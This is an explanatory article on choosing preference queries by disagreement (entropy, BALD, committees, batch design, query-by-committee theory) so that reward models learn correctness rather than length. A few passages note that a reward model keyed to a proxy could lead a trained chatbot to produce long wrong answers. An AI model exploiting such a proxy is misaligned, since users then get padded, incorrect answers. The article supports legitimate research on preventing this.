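# Choosing preference queries by disagreement to separate intended rewards from proxies

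## What makes a preference query able to separate two reward hypotheses?

Preference learning trains AI systems on human comparisons. A person looks at two responses from a chatbot, or two motions of a robot arm, and picks the better one. The request to choose is a *preference query*, and the answer is a *label*. Developers fit a *reward model* to the labels, which learns to give the preferred options higher scores. They then train the chatbot or robot to get high scores. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

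A preference label records which response a person preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and warned that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, which is correct but also many times longer. The label is therefore consistent with both a reward model that favors correct answers and one that favors long answers.

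Each of those accounts of what the labels reward is a *reward hypothesis*. Correctness is the *intended feature*, the property people want rewarded. Length is a *proxy feature*, which accompanies correctness in the data but is not what people want rewarded. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when a reward model comes to depend on the proxy. In language models the proxy is very often length, the recurring example in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026).

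Separating the two hypotheses takes a *conflicting pair*, one on which they predict opposite preferences, such as a short correct answer beside a long wrong one. More pairs like the South African one would not help. In *active learning*, the learner picks the examples that people label, usually from a *pool*, a fixed set of unlabelled pairs. The standard comparison is the *random baseline*, the same training procedure with queries drawn at random. A learner that sought out conflicting pairs should beat that baseline, and a small calculation shows by how much.

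### What one answer is worth

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into predicted answers. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction, because the differences stay the same.

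A query can separate two reward hypotheses exactly to the extent that, under the formula, they assign different probabilities to its answer. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. If "correct" assigned it 0.8 and "long" assigned it 0.2, the odds shift fourfold towards "correct". If both assigned it 0.8, the odds don't change, however firmly the person answered.

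*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who has taught a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee but paid little attention to how close the mug came to a person. The robot then shows the user two trajectories and asks them to judge the two on that distance alone. If both trajectories pass equally close to the person, the choice gives the model no information.

### Ignorance and noise

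A learner can be unsure which answer will be preferred because its reward hypotheses disagree, or because each hypothesis predicts an even choice. Only disagreement makes the query useful for separating the hypotheses. Suppose the learner gives even odds to two hypotheses, one that rewards correctness and one that rewards length. When answer A is more correct and answer B is longer, the correctness hypothesis gives A a 0.8 probability of being preferred and the length hypothesis gives it 0.2, so the learner's overall forecast is 0.5. When the answers are equally correct and equally long, both hypotheses give 0.5, so the overall forecast is also 0.5 and can't be used to tell the two pairs apart.

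Uncertainty about the conflicting pair is *epistemic*: it comes from not knowing what people reward, and labels remove it. The matched pair is uncertain because human answers vary, and this *label noise* remains however many labels are collected. A learner that always queried the pair it found hardest to predict would use much of its query budget on pairs with near-random answers, so most scoring formulas for queries are designed to isolate the epistemic uncertainty.

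Label noise is large in practice, even among experts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers for *JudgmentBench* and collected 1,530 comparisons between AI-written documents, which were generated at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. They agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, but some of the disagreement may come from differences in the texts, because colleagues mostly saw different versions of the documents.

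Comparisons alone cannot show how noisy the judges are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each response an average reward and a spread around it. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a small gap between averages with consistent judgements can produce the same preferences as a large gap with erratic ones. The paper addresses this by adding information about how likely each individual response is to clear two fixed thresholds.

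### Correct or long: the arithmetic

Suppose the "correct" and "long" hypotheses agree on 95% of the pairs in a pool. On the other 5%, the conflicting pairs, each hypothesis assigns probability 0.8 to the response it ranks higher. On the 95%, they predict the same probabilities, so labels there don't help distinguish them. The learner starts at even odds and stops when the odds favour either hypothesis by at least 99 to 1.

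Each answer on a conflicting pair multiplies or divides the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds depend on the net lead, the number of answers for one hypothesis minus the number for the other. A lead of three gives odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, which is not enough, so the learner needs a lead of four, which gives 256 to 1.

If "correct" is the true account, the learner needs about 6.6 conflicting labels on average before it stops. Each conflicting label raises the lead of "correct" by one with probability 0.8 and lowers it by one with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.6. The learner stops when the odds reach 256 to 1 for either account, which corresponds to a lead of four. It stops on the right side with probability 256/257 and on the wrong side with probability 1/257, so the average final lead is 4 × 255/257, or about 3.97. Dividing this by the average gain of 0.6 gives 6.6 labels.

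With random queries, only one label in twenty falls on a conflicting pair, so the average number of queries needed rises from 6.6 to 6.6 × 20, or about 132. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that pace, the selected queries would take about 13 minutes and the random ones over four hours.

The stopping rule is old. Naghshvar and Javidi (*Active sequential hypothesis testing*, 2013) trace the case of two hypotheses and one kind of observation to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose sequential probability ratio test is optimal for it. Herman Chernoff later let the experimenter choose among several kinds of observation. His rule is to pick the observation that best discriminates the hypothesis that currently looks most likely from its rivals. In the example, that observation is always a conflicting pair.

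With noisier answers, the learner needs more labels whether it selects queries or picks them at random, but the ratio between the two stays about the same. At the lawyers' 66.9% instead of 80%, each answer only roughly doubles the odds of the hypothesis it favors. The learner then needs seven more answers favoring one hypothesis than the other. That takes about 20 labels on queries where the hypotheses conflict or 408 on random queries, so selection still cuts the number of labels by a factor of about twenty.

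### The ceiling on savings

If a share p of the pairs in the pool conflict, random choice needs 1/p labels on average to get one useful label. Perfect selection can therefore reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of 1/p, which is 100 if one pair in a hundred conflicts and 2 if half of them do. Selection can help most when the proxy closely tracks the intended feature, because conflicting pairs are then rare.

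Choosing queries by disagreement helps little on some preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses data in which chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length barely predicts which response wins. If the longer response wins only slightly more than half the time, a reward for length contradicts the human choice on nearly half the pairs, and labels on randomly chosen pairs will expose it almost as fast as labels on pairs chosen by disagreement.

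Another reason the 1/p figure is a ceiling is that it assumes agreeing pairs carry no evidence, when they often do. Two hypotheses can favour the same response with different confidence. Suppose that on the 95% of pairs where they agree, "correct" gives the winner a probability of 0.8 and "long" gives it 0.6. If "correct" is true, a label on one of these pairs carries on average about a ninth of the evidence of a label on a conflicting pair. But there are nineteen times as many agreeing pairs, so random labelling gets much of its evidence from them, and the advantage of perfect selection drops from 20 to about 6.5. Human inconsistency is useful here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that noisy choices of the Bradley-Terry kind reveal how strong a preference is, whereas noiseless choices reveal only its direction.

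The number of labels a learner needs also depends on how well it finds the conflicting pairs. If only half of the queries it selects really conflict, it needs about 13 labels instead of 6.6, which is a tenth of what random selection needs rather than a twentieth. If a tenth conflict, it needs 66, half of what random selection needs. In general, selection reduces the number of labels by a factor equal to the share of conflicting pairs among the selected queries divided by their share in the pool.

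Queries that separate the two hypotheses are hard to recognise before they are labelled. Naghshvar and Javidi's theory assumes that the experimenter knows what every hypothesis predicts for every possible observation. A program can work out what "long" predicts by counting words. To work out what "correct" predicts, the learner must already be able to tell which answer is right, and the purpose of the labels was to teach it to care about that. Separating pairs are easy to find after people have voted. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of 1,000 pairs from human votes in which the losing response is at least 1.3 times longer and has at least as much formatting. A learner deciding what to ask can't use this filter because it doesn't have the votes yet.

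The learner can have some grasp of both features beforehand. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on bird photographs where the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. This is the same overlap as in the example, though the labels were classes, not preferences. When the images to label were those the network was least sure of, a pretrained network needed a fifth as many labels as with random choice, which is a good result but well short of a twentyfold reduction. Without pretraining, choosing images this way was no better than random choice, or was worse. This is probably because pretraining had already made bird and background easy to tell apart inside the network, so mismatched images stood out.

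Another approach is to generate the rival hypotheses deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) first learns several different functions that all fit the ambiguous training data, then uses a few labels to identify the intended one. With either approach, the learner can only look for conflicts between hypotheses it can represent.

### Hypotheses that a pool cannot separate

If the overlap rises from 95% to 100%, the ceiling 1/p goes to infinity, but so does the number of labels needed, because no pairs that separate the hypotheses are left to select. When two hypotheses give the same probabilities on every pair in the pool, labels from that pool cannot change the odds between them, regardless of their number or order.

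Suppose a linear reward model has one weight on correctness and one on length, and the two responses in every pair differ by the same amount on both features. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on those differences, as Liu and colleagues explain, and the regression can determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.39 on correctness and 0 on length fit exactly as well as 0 and 1.39, or as 3 and −1.61, which penalizes length. But when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one, the three models give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.99 of being preferred.

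Small pools cause a milder version of the same problem. If the two rewards disagree on 5% of pairs, a pool of 40 contains about two such pairs. Even a perfect selector that finds both can reach odds of at most 16 to 1 between the rewards, unless it asks several people about the same pair.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that the choice probabilities for every possible pair of behaviours determine the total reward of every behaviour, up to a constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise defines identifiability in terms of an "infinite, exhaustive" dataset of preferences. A pool is finite and contains only the pairs someone happened to collect, so it may not separate two reward hypotheses even when the full set of pairs would.

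Even an exhaustive dataset can separate two reward hypotheses only if people answer according to reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend to some differences but not others, and who otherwise fall back on a default leaning. It proves that any candidate reward can reproduce the observed choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. Without some restriction on attention and defaults, a bigger reward model or more labels collected passively cannot determine which reward is correct.

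A query can rule out one proxy without ruling out the others. Comparing a short, correct, confident answer with a long, wrong, hesitant one separates "correct" from "long" but not from "confident". This matters because proxies are correlated. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a language model, its responses got shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

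The lawyers' judgments suggest that preferences can depend on both quality and length, whereas the example assumes that only "correct" or only "long" is rewarded. Quality and length were strongly correlated in the original documents, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in each of 300 comparisons to reverse which was longer, and asked returning lawyers to judge again. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better document was associated with its length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and they caution that in legal work some of the length may itself be quality. Taken at face value, a share above one half means that lawyers would prefer a longer, weaker document to a shorter, better one slightly more than half the time.

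A learner that considers only "correct" and "long" handles such people badly. If their answers on conflicting pairs are equally likely to favour either hypothesis, one will still gain a net lead of four by chance, after 16 labels on average. The learner then stops with odds of 256 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis.

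## How does a learner score which query to ask next?

A learner can't know in advance which pairs conflict, so it estimates this from its own reward models. The usual method keeps a *committee*, a set of reward models that all fit the labels collected so far, and compares their predictions on every unlabelled pair. A formula called an *acquisition rule* turns those predictions into a score for each pair. The learner sends the top-scoring pair to a person, updates the committee with the answer, and scores the remaining pairs again.

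A committee of four can show how the rules differ. Two members reward correctness and two reward length, and each gives a probability that a person will prefer response A to response B. On a matched pair, where the responses are equally correct and equally long, all four give 0.5. On a strong conflict, where A is correct and B is far longer, the two that reward correctness give 0.9 and the two that reward length give 0.1. On a mild conflict, where A is slightly more correct and B is slightly longer, they give 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

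| Rule | Matched pair | Strong conflict | Mild conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vote disagreement | tie | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of predictions | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.029 |

### Scoring the average prediction

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the pair whose answer the committee as a whole finds hardest to predict. It averages the members' predictions to get p̄ and scores the pair by the entropy

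h(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄),

which is 1 bit at p̄ = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. All three pairs average 0.5, so the rule can't choose between them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the entropy rule to regression problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. There the noise adds the same constant to every score and does no harm. With yes-or-no labels the noise varies from query to query, so the score mixes it with epistemic uncertainty.

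*Volume removal* looks different but has the same weakness. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to learn how people want a car to drive. The candidate reward functions form a region, each answer cuts away part of it, and the rule picks the query with the largest expected cut. Because people answer noisily, the cut is partial: a hypothesis that gave the observed answer a probability of 0.9 keeps 0.9 of its weight. The expected share removed is

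1 − Σ p̄(q)²,

where the sum runs over the possible answers q. With two possible answers this equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), which depends only on the average prediction. On pairwise queries, volume removal therefore ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

After an answer on the strong conflict, two members lose a tenth of their weight and two lose nine tenths. After an answer on the matched pair, all four lose half. The total loss is the same, but only the answer on the strong conflict changes which members have the most weight. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that even a query that shows the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the optimiser usually settles on a more informative query first.

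### Scoring the disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement counts votes. If a fraction p of the committee favours A, the score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the vote splits evenly. A prediction of 0.6 counts as much as a prediction of 0.9, so the strong and mild conflicts get the same score. The matched pair is a tie, but real networks rarely output exactly 0.5, and predictions of 0.501, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.499 would give it 0.25 as well. Small committees also make the score coarse. With five members it can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so a large pool may have thousands of pairs tied for first place.

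Scoring each query by the variance of the predicted probabilities fixes this. The score is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)² over the members, where pᵢ is member i's prediction and p̄ is the mean prediction. It is 0.16 for the strong conflict, 0.01 for the mild one and 0 for the matched pair.

Liu and colleagues list a version that uses the variance of the reward difference instead of the variance of the probability, which can change how queries rank. Suppose two members put A ahead by 3 points and two put it ahead by 6. The variance of the reward difference is 2.25, compared with 0.16 for the mild conflict, yet the members predict nearly the same answer, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998. The learner would therefore learn less from a label on this query than from one on the mild conflict.

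*Expected information gain* measures how much the answer to a query should reduce the entropy of the distribution over reward models. Houlsby and colleagues call their version Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. On the strong conflict, four equally likely members start with 2 bits of entropy. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule changes their probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 1.469 bits. If the person picks B, the probabilities are reversed and the entropy is the same, so the expected gain is 0.531 bits.

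Computed this way, the score needs a trial update for every possible answer to every pair, or 300,000 updates for a pool of 150,000 pairs. Houlsby and colleagues avoid them by rewriting the same quantity as

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(pᵢ).

The first term is the uncertainty-sampling score, and the second is the noise that would remain if the learner knew which member was right. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 − 0.469, again 0.531 bits, for the strong conflict and 1 − 1 = 0 for the matched pair.

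Variance and information gain rank these queries the same way, but they don't always agree. Predictions of 0.99, 0.99, 0.79 and 0.79 have a variance of 0.01, the same as the mild conflict, but an information gain of 0.089 bits, three times as much. If the person unexpectedly picks B, the odds shift 21-fold against the members that gave A a probability of 0.99, and variance doesn't reflect this shift.

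Experimental evidence on which rule is best is mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared the rules on 12 simulated control tasks, using five ways of representing uncertainty. Information gain did best overall, followed by vote disagreement and then entropy, the order that the four-member example suggests. But *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that vote disagreement in a committee of separately trained networks outperformed the alternatives tested, including information gain. The rules converge when every member is very confident, with predictions close to 0 or 1, because the noise term then vanishes and information gain ranks pairs by how evenly the votes split.

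### Building the committee

The formulas assume that the members represent the reward models that are still plausible. The most direct way to get such members is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Shin and colleagues found that this alone made the members diverse enough. Bootstrapping adds variety by giving each member its own random resample of the labels, with some labels repeated and others left out.

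Training several full networks takes a lot of compute. A committee can use less by sharing most of one network and giving each member a separate final layer. Dropout uses a single network and switches off a random subset of units on each pass, so repeated passes give different predictions. But members that share most of their weights also share most of what they have learned. If they have all learned to reward length, they will agree on exactly the pairs that would expose the mistake.

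Zhou and Biyik instead adapt the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. In their version the hidden quantity is the set of network weights and each human answer is a measurement. A full filter would store how uncertain every weight is and how it varies with every other weight, which takes 25 million numbers for a network of 5,000 weights. They reduce the problem in four steps:

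1. They train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. They extract the main directions in which the weights moved. Any candidate reward model is then θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the final snapshot, A holds the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. The filter keeps a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over z. When a label y arrives, it compares y with its prediction ŷ and moves the mean of z by K(y − ŷ). The gain K is larger in directions where the filter is uncertain and the prediction is sensitive. The uncertainty in those directions then shrinks.
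4. They draw 100 values of z from the distribution, turn each into a reward model, and use these as the committee for computing information gain.

The filter updates on only the newest label, whereas the competing methods retrained on all the labels. A run of 60 queries took about 12 minutes, while a method that samples final layers by Markov chain Monte Carlo took 13 hours. The filter also predicted held-out preferences about as well as that method and better than a five-network committee, dropout or a Laplace approximation (which fits a Gaussian around one trained network). These tests used labels from a program that made errors at a set rate. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well.

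Choosing the queries contributed little to the filter's success. On the study's measure of learning speed, selected queries improved the five-network committee by 0.12 over random ones (p < 0.001), but improved the filter by only 0.01 (p = 0.077). The filter learned more from each label than the committee did, whether the pairs were selected or random. Better uncertainty estimates therefore don't guarantee a larger benefit from selection.

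The Gaussian also limits the method when the aim is to expose a proxy. It has a single peak, which is why Zhou and Biyik present the method as suited to learning one person's preferences. It can represent a smooth trade-off between the weights on correctness and length, but not two distinct explanations of the person's choices, "correct" and "long", with nothing plausible in between.

### Choosing several queries at once

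Learners often choose queries in batches because retraining after every label is slow and several people may be labelling in parallel. The obvious method, taking the k pairs with the highest scores, can produce a batch of near-copies of one question, because similar queries tend to have similar scores (*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, 2022).

Each score assumes that the learner will ask only that query. Two copies of the strong conflict score 0.531 bits each, which adds up to 1.062 bits, but asking both provides only 0.742 bits because the first answer already gives much of the information in the second. The scores of ten copies add up to 5.31 bits, although there is only one bit to learn about which feature the person rewards. A better second query might separate two committee members that agree about correctness but differ over confident tone. If it split the committee just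 as sharply, the two queries would together provide 1.062 bits.

BatchBALD extends BALD by scoring a batch on the information in all its answers together. The number of possible answer patterns doubles with each added pair, reaching 1,024 for ten pairs and about 10¹⁵ for fifty, so large batches need approximations. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD can also mix label noise back into its scores. The paper's alternative uses the members' predicted probabilities instead of the possible answers. Those probabilities vary only because the members differ, and the resulting score is more accurate and fast enough for larger batches.

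Other methods keep the single-query scores and add a preference for variety. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from preferences, includes several. One sorts the candidate queries into clusters and takes the central query of each. Another, successive elimination, compares queries that lie close together and discards the less informative one until k remain. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) favours a *determinantal point process*, which gives each possible batch a probability that rises with its scores and falls with the similarity of its queries. For two queries with scores s₁ and s₂ and similarity c, a simple version makes the probability proportional to

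s₁² s₂² (1 − c²).

Identical queries have c = 1, so a batch that contains both has probability zero.

That penalty can be too strong when labels are noisy. A second copy of the strong conflict still adds 0.211 bits, seven times what the mild conflict adds on its own. If conflicting pairs are rare and all look alike, a learner that favours variety will skip useful repeats and choose new pairs that provide almost no information.

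*D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, gets variety from the mathematics of the reward model and needs no separate similarity measure. For a linear reward model, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as the matrix

I = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers A and Δφ lists the differences between the two responses on each feature. (In the vote formula, p was a share of votes. Here it is a prediction.) The learner adds up the matrices for a batch and picks the batch whose sum has the largest determinant, which corresponds to the smallest region of remaining uncertainty about the weights.

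With two features, correctness and length, this rule favors pairs in which the features conflict. Suppose p is 0.5 for every pair, and A leads by one unit on both features in ten pairs. The sum of their matrices has determinant 0, and adding more such pairs leaves it at 0 because they give information only about the sum of the two weights. Replacing one of the ten with a pair in which A is one unit more correct and B is one unit longer raises the determinant to 2.25. Replacing five raises it to 6.25, the maximum for ten pairs of these two kinds. A pair matched on both features has Δφ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

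The same criterion can also select annotators, by choosing a pair together with the person best placed to judge it. Its weakness is that it takes the features as given and relies on a local approximation around the current reward model. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

### What the learner should try to learn

Information gain gives equal weight to every uncertain parameter, including those unrelated to the proxy. Suppose one correctness member and one length member also assume that the person answers consistently, while the other two assume erratic answers. On a pair where A is both more correct and longer, the members that assume consistency predict 0.9 and the other two predict 0.6. The information gain is 0.091 bits, three times that of the mild conflict, so the learner would ask this query first. The answer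 would help the learner estimate the person's consistency without showing whether they reward correctness or length.

Houlsby and colleagues describe a correction for such cases. The learner separates the parameters of interest from "nuisance" parameters, and averages over the nuisance parameters before computing either entropy. Both reward hypotheses then predict 0.75 on that pair, so its score drops to 0, while the mild conflict still scores 0.029 bits. But someone has to decide which parameters are nuisance parameters, and this is hard in a neural network because no single weight represents length.

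Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD ignores which inputs the model will be used on, so it can favour data of little relevance. Their score measures the information a query is expected to give about predictions on those inputs, instead of about the model's parameters.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what counts as a relevant difference. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward models w and w′ behave. The score of a query is

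Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q and the expectations are over reward models drawn from the current distribution. The result is the expected similarity of two reward models drawn at random after the person has answered. A high score means that the models still in play would mostly behave alike. Information gain is the special case in which f measures how sharply the distribution has narrowed.

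In the four-member example, let f be 1 if two members reward the same feature and 0 otherwise. Before any query, two random members match with probability 0.5. After an answer on the strong conflict, that probability rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It rises only to 0.52 after the mild conflict and stays at 0.5 after the query about consistency, so the consistency query drops from second place to below the mild conflict.

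Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f, based on whether two reward models predict the same answers, assign equivalent rewards, or rank behaviours alike. In each test the learner asked about one setting and had to perform in another. In one simulation, it asked about a feeding robot with one make of arm and applied the reward to a different make. In another, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied the reward to a philosophy forum. The new rules beat information gain in all the settings, by up to 85%. In the Reddit test, though, a randomly generated weighting of features such as sentiment and readability stood in for a person. The rule based on predicted answers also ended up beating the ranking-based rule on the ranking measure, so matching f to the final goal isn't always best.

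The target can be narrower still if the learner only needs to find the best behaviour. Ellis and colleagues describe a rule by Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith that looks for two plausible reward functions where the best behaviour under each scores badly under the other, and shows the person those two behaviours. This rule found good behaviour with fewer queries than information gain, but it must compute the best behaviour for many candidate rewards. The method in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) avoids that computation. Its variant for finding the best trajectory came closest to that trajectory when data were very limited, while the rule for learning the whole reward could do better only after many queries.

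Because the target is defined by behaviour, the choice of test cases is critical. Ellis and colleagues recommend computing f on cases that represent the setting where the reward model will be used. If those cases contain no short correct answers beside long wrong ones, f can be the same whether the reward model favours correct answers or long ones, and the rule gives a query no credit for telling the two apart. A chatbot trained on the resulting reward model could then produce the long wrong answers that were missing from the test cases.

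## What does query-by-committee theory guarantee?

An acquisition rule ranks queries but gives no estimate of how many labels the learner will need in total. There is a theorem about that total for query by committee, the procedure that later committee methods are based on. The theorem is easiest to follow when the learner is searching for a single number.

Suppose a person prefers a correct answer to a wrong one unless the wrong one is more than w words longer, in which case they prefer the wrong one. The learner starts with a range of 0 to 1,000 for w. It has a large supply of pairs, each with a correct answer and a longer wrong one, and the length gaps are spread evenly over that range. To mispredict the person's preference on at most 1% of pairs, the learner has to estimate w to within about 10 words.

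Binary search does this in seven labels. The learner asks about a gap of 500 words, then 250 or 750, and each answer halves the interval that could contain w. Seven halvings divide it by 128, which leaves under 8 words. A random pair helps only if its gap falls inside the remaining interval, and once that is 10 words wide, only one pair in a hundred does. Random labelling therefore takes on the order of 100 labels to reach an error of 0.01 and 1,000 to reach 0.001, while binary search takes 7 and 10. In general, the number of labels grows as 1/ε for random labelling and as log(1/ε) for binary search, where ε is the target error (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

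### The algorithm

Binary search works here because the learner can locate the midpoint. For a reward model with hundreds of weights, finding the query that halves the surviving hypotheses is usually impractical. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposes approximating it by training an even number of learners on the same labels and looking for an input on which half predict one answer and half the other. As the committee grows, such a query comes closer to halving the hypotheses exactly, which gives 1 bit of information.

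Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the version with two members. Applied to preferences, it runs as follows:

1. Draw an unlabelled pair at random.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the *version space*, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far.
3. If both predict the same preference, discard the pair and go back to step 1.
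4. If they differ, ask the person, and remove every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.
5. Stop after a long enough run of discards, and use a randomly drawn survivor to make predictions.

The required run is (1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ)) consecutive discards, where ε is the target error, n is the number of labels so far and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For an error of 1% and a failure chance of 5%, that is about 900 discards after ten labels.

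On the word-gap problem, a two-member committee gains 0.84 bits per label on average, so it needs about eight labels where binary search needs seven. However, it has to search through many unlabelled pairs to find ones its members disagree on. When the interval is 10 words wide, two random survivors disagree on only one pair in 300. Seung and colleagues point out that the time needed to find a query grows as the inverse of the error.

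### What the theorem says

Seung and colleagues also studied the perceptron, which multiplies each feature by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. A linear reward model with a perfectly consistent judge is a perceptron, because the person prefers A whenever the weighted sum of the feature differences is positive. The error fell exponentially with the number of labels when queries were selected, but only in inverse proportion to that number when queries were random. The calculation used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations agreed with it. However, the two errors stayed close until the learner had about as many labels as weights, so a reward model with 1,000 features would gain little from selection during its first thousand labels.

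Freund and colleagues supplied a rigorous result. It uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of pairs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For a linear reward model this is the number of weights. If every query gains at least g bits on average, whatever came before it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm reaches error ε with fewer than

(10(d + 1)/g) ln(4m₀/δ)

labels. Here m₀ bounds the number of unlabelled pairs it examines, and grows slightly faster than 1/ε.

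The theorem is much more useful for its growth rate than for its actual numbers. On the word-gap problem, with δ = 0.05, its bound is 487 labels for an error of 0.01, which is more than random labelling needs. For an error of 0.0001, the bound rises only to 609 labels, while random labelling needs roughly 10,000.

Freund and colleagues proved that perceptrons meet the condition on g when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform, once labels for randomly chosen inputs have narrowed the hypotheses to a cone. But the gain they can guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. With 20 features and a cone reaching 26 degrees from its axis, the guaranteed gain is about 0.00002 bits per label. The replica calculation suggests that the real gain is much larger.

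### Why so few labels are enough

The proof compares two totals. The first is the information in the labels of all m pairs the learner has seen, including those it didn't query. On the word-gap problem, m pairs have only m + 1 possible labellings, because every consistent set of answers switches at one point. The labels of 1,000 pairs therefore hold less than 10 bits. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of possible labellings is at most (em/d)^d, so the total grows only about as fast as d log m.

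The second total is the information in the labels the learner requested. If each requested label yields at least g bits, n of them yield at least about gn bits. These labels are a subset of the m labels, so gn cannot exceed d log m, and n can be at most about (d/g) log m. With d = 1 and g = 0.84, the learner can make at most about 12 queries in the first thousand pairs and 24 in the first million.

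The gaps between queries must therefore lengthen until the stopping rule applies. A long gap means that two committee members, drawn at random from the surviving hypotheses, rarely disagree. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis was drawn from the same prior as the committee, which makes it statistically equivalent to any other surviving hypothesis. A committee member is therefore wrong as often as two members disagree.

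The guarantee depends on the random stream as well as on high information gain. Freund and colleagues show this with a problem that has two thresholds. If the switching point w differs between coding and medical questions, a learner that constructs the most informative query can ask about coding every time, gain a full bit from each answer, and never learn about medicine. Its overall error then stays above one sixth. Query by committee avoids this because coding pairs soon stop causing disagreement while medical pairs keep causing it. The guarantee therefore applies to a learner that filters random pairs, and it doesn't automatically extend to one that takes the top-scoring pair under an acquisition rule.

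### Where reward models break the assumptions

The theorem requires the true hypothesis to be in the class. Suppose the learner considers only "correct" and "long", but the person prefers the correct answer unless the other is more than 300 words longer. An answer about a gap of 100 words removes "long", an answer about a gap of 500 removes "correct", and no hypothesis is left. Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, say that assuming the class contains the truth "can hardly ever be justified in practice". The guarantee also fails if the prior gives the truth no probability, but a merely inaccurate prior does less harm. If the prior understates the truth's probability by up to a factor of ten, the bound on unlabelled pairs rises about a hundredfold, but the bound on labels rises only by an amount proportional to the logarithm of ten.

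Labels must also be noiseless, because a single wrong answer permanently removes the true hypothesis. If people answered with the 66.9% accuracy of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, all seven answers in the binary search would be right only 6% of the time. Freund and colleagues left noise as an open problem. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) explain in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* that a model that outputs probabilities, as a Bradley-Terry reward model does, rules out almost nothing, so the learner has to weight hypotheses by how well they fit instead of eliminating them. They drew committees from an approximation to those weights and used them to choose training examples for a program that labels parts of speech. Even a committee of two greatly reduced the annotation needed.

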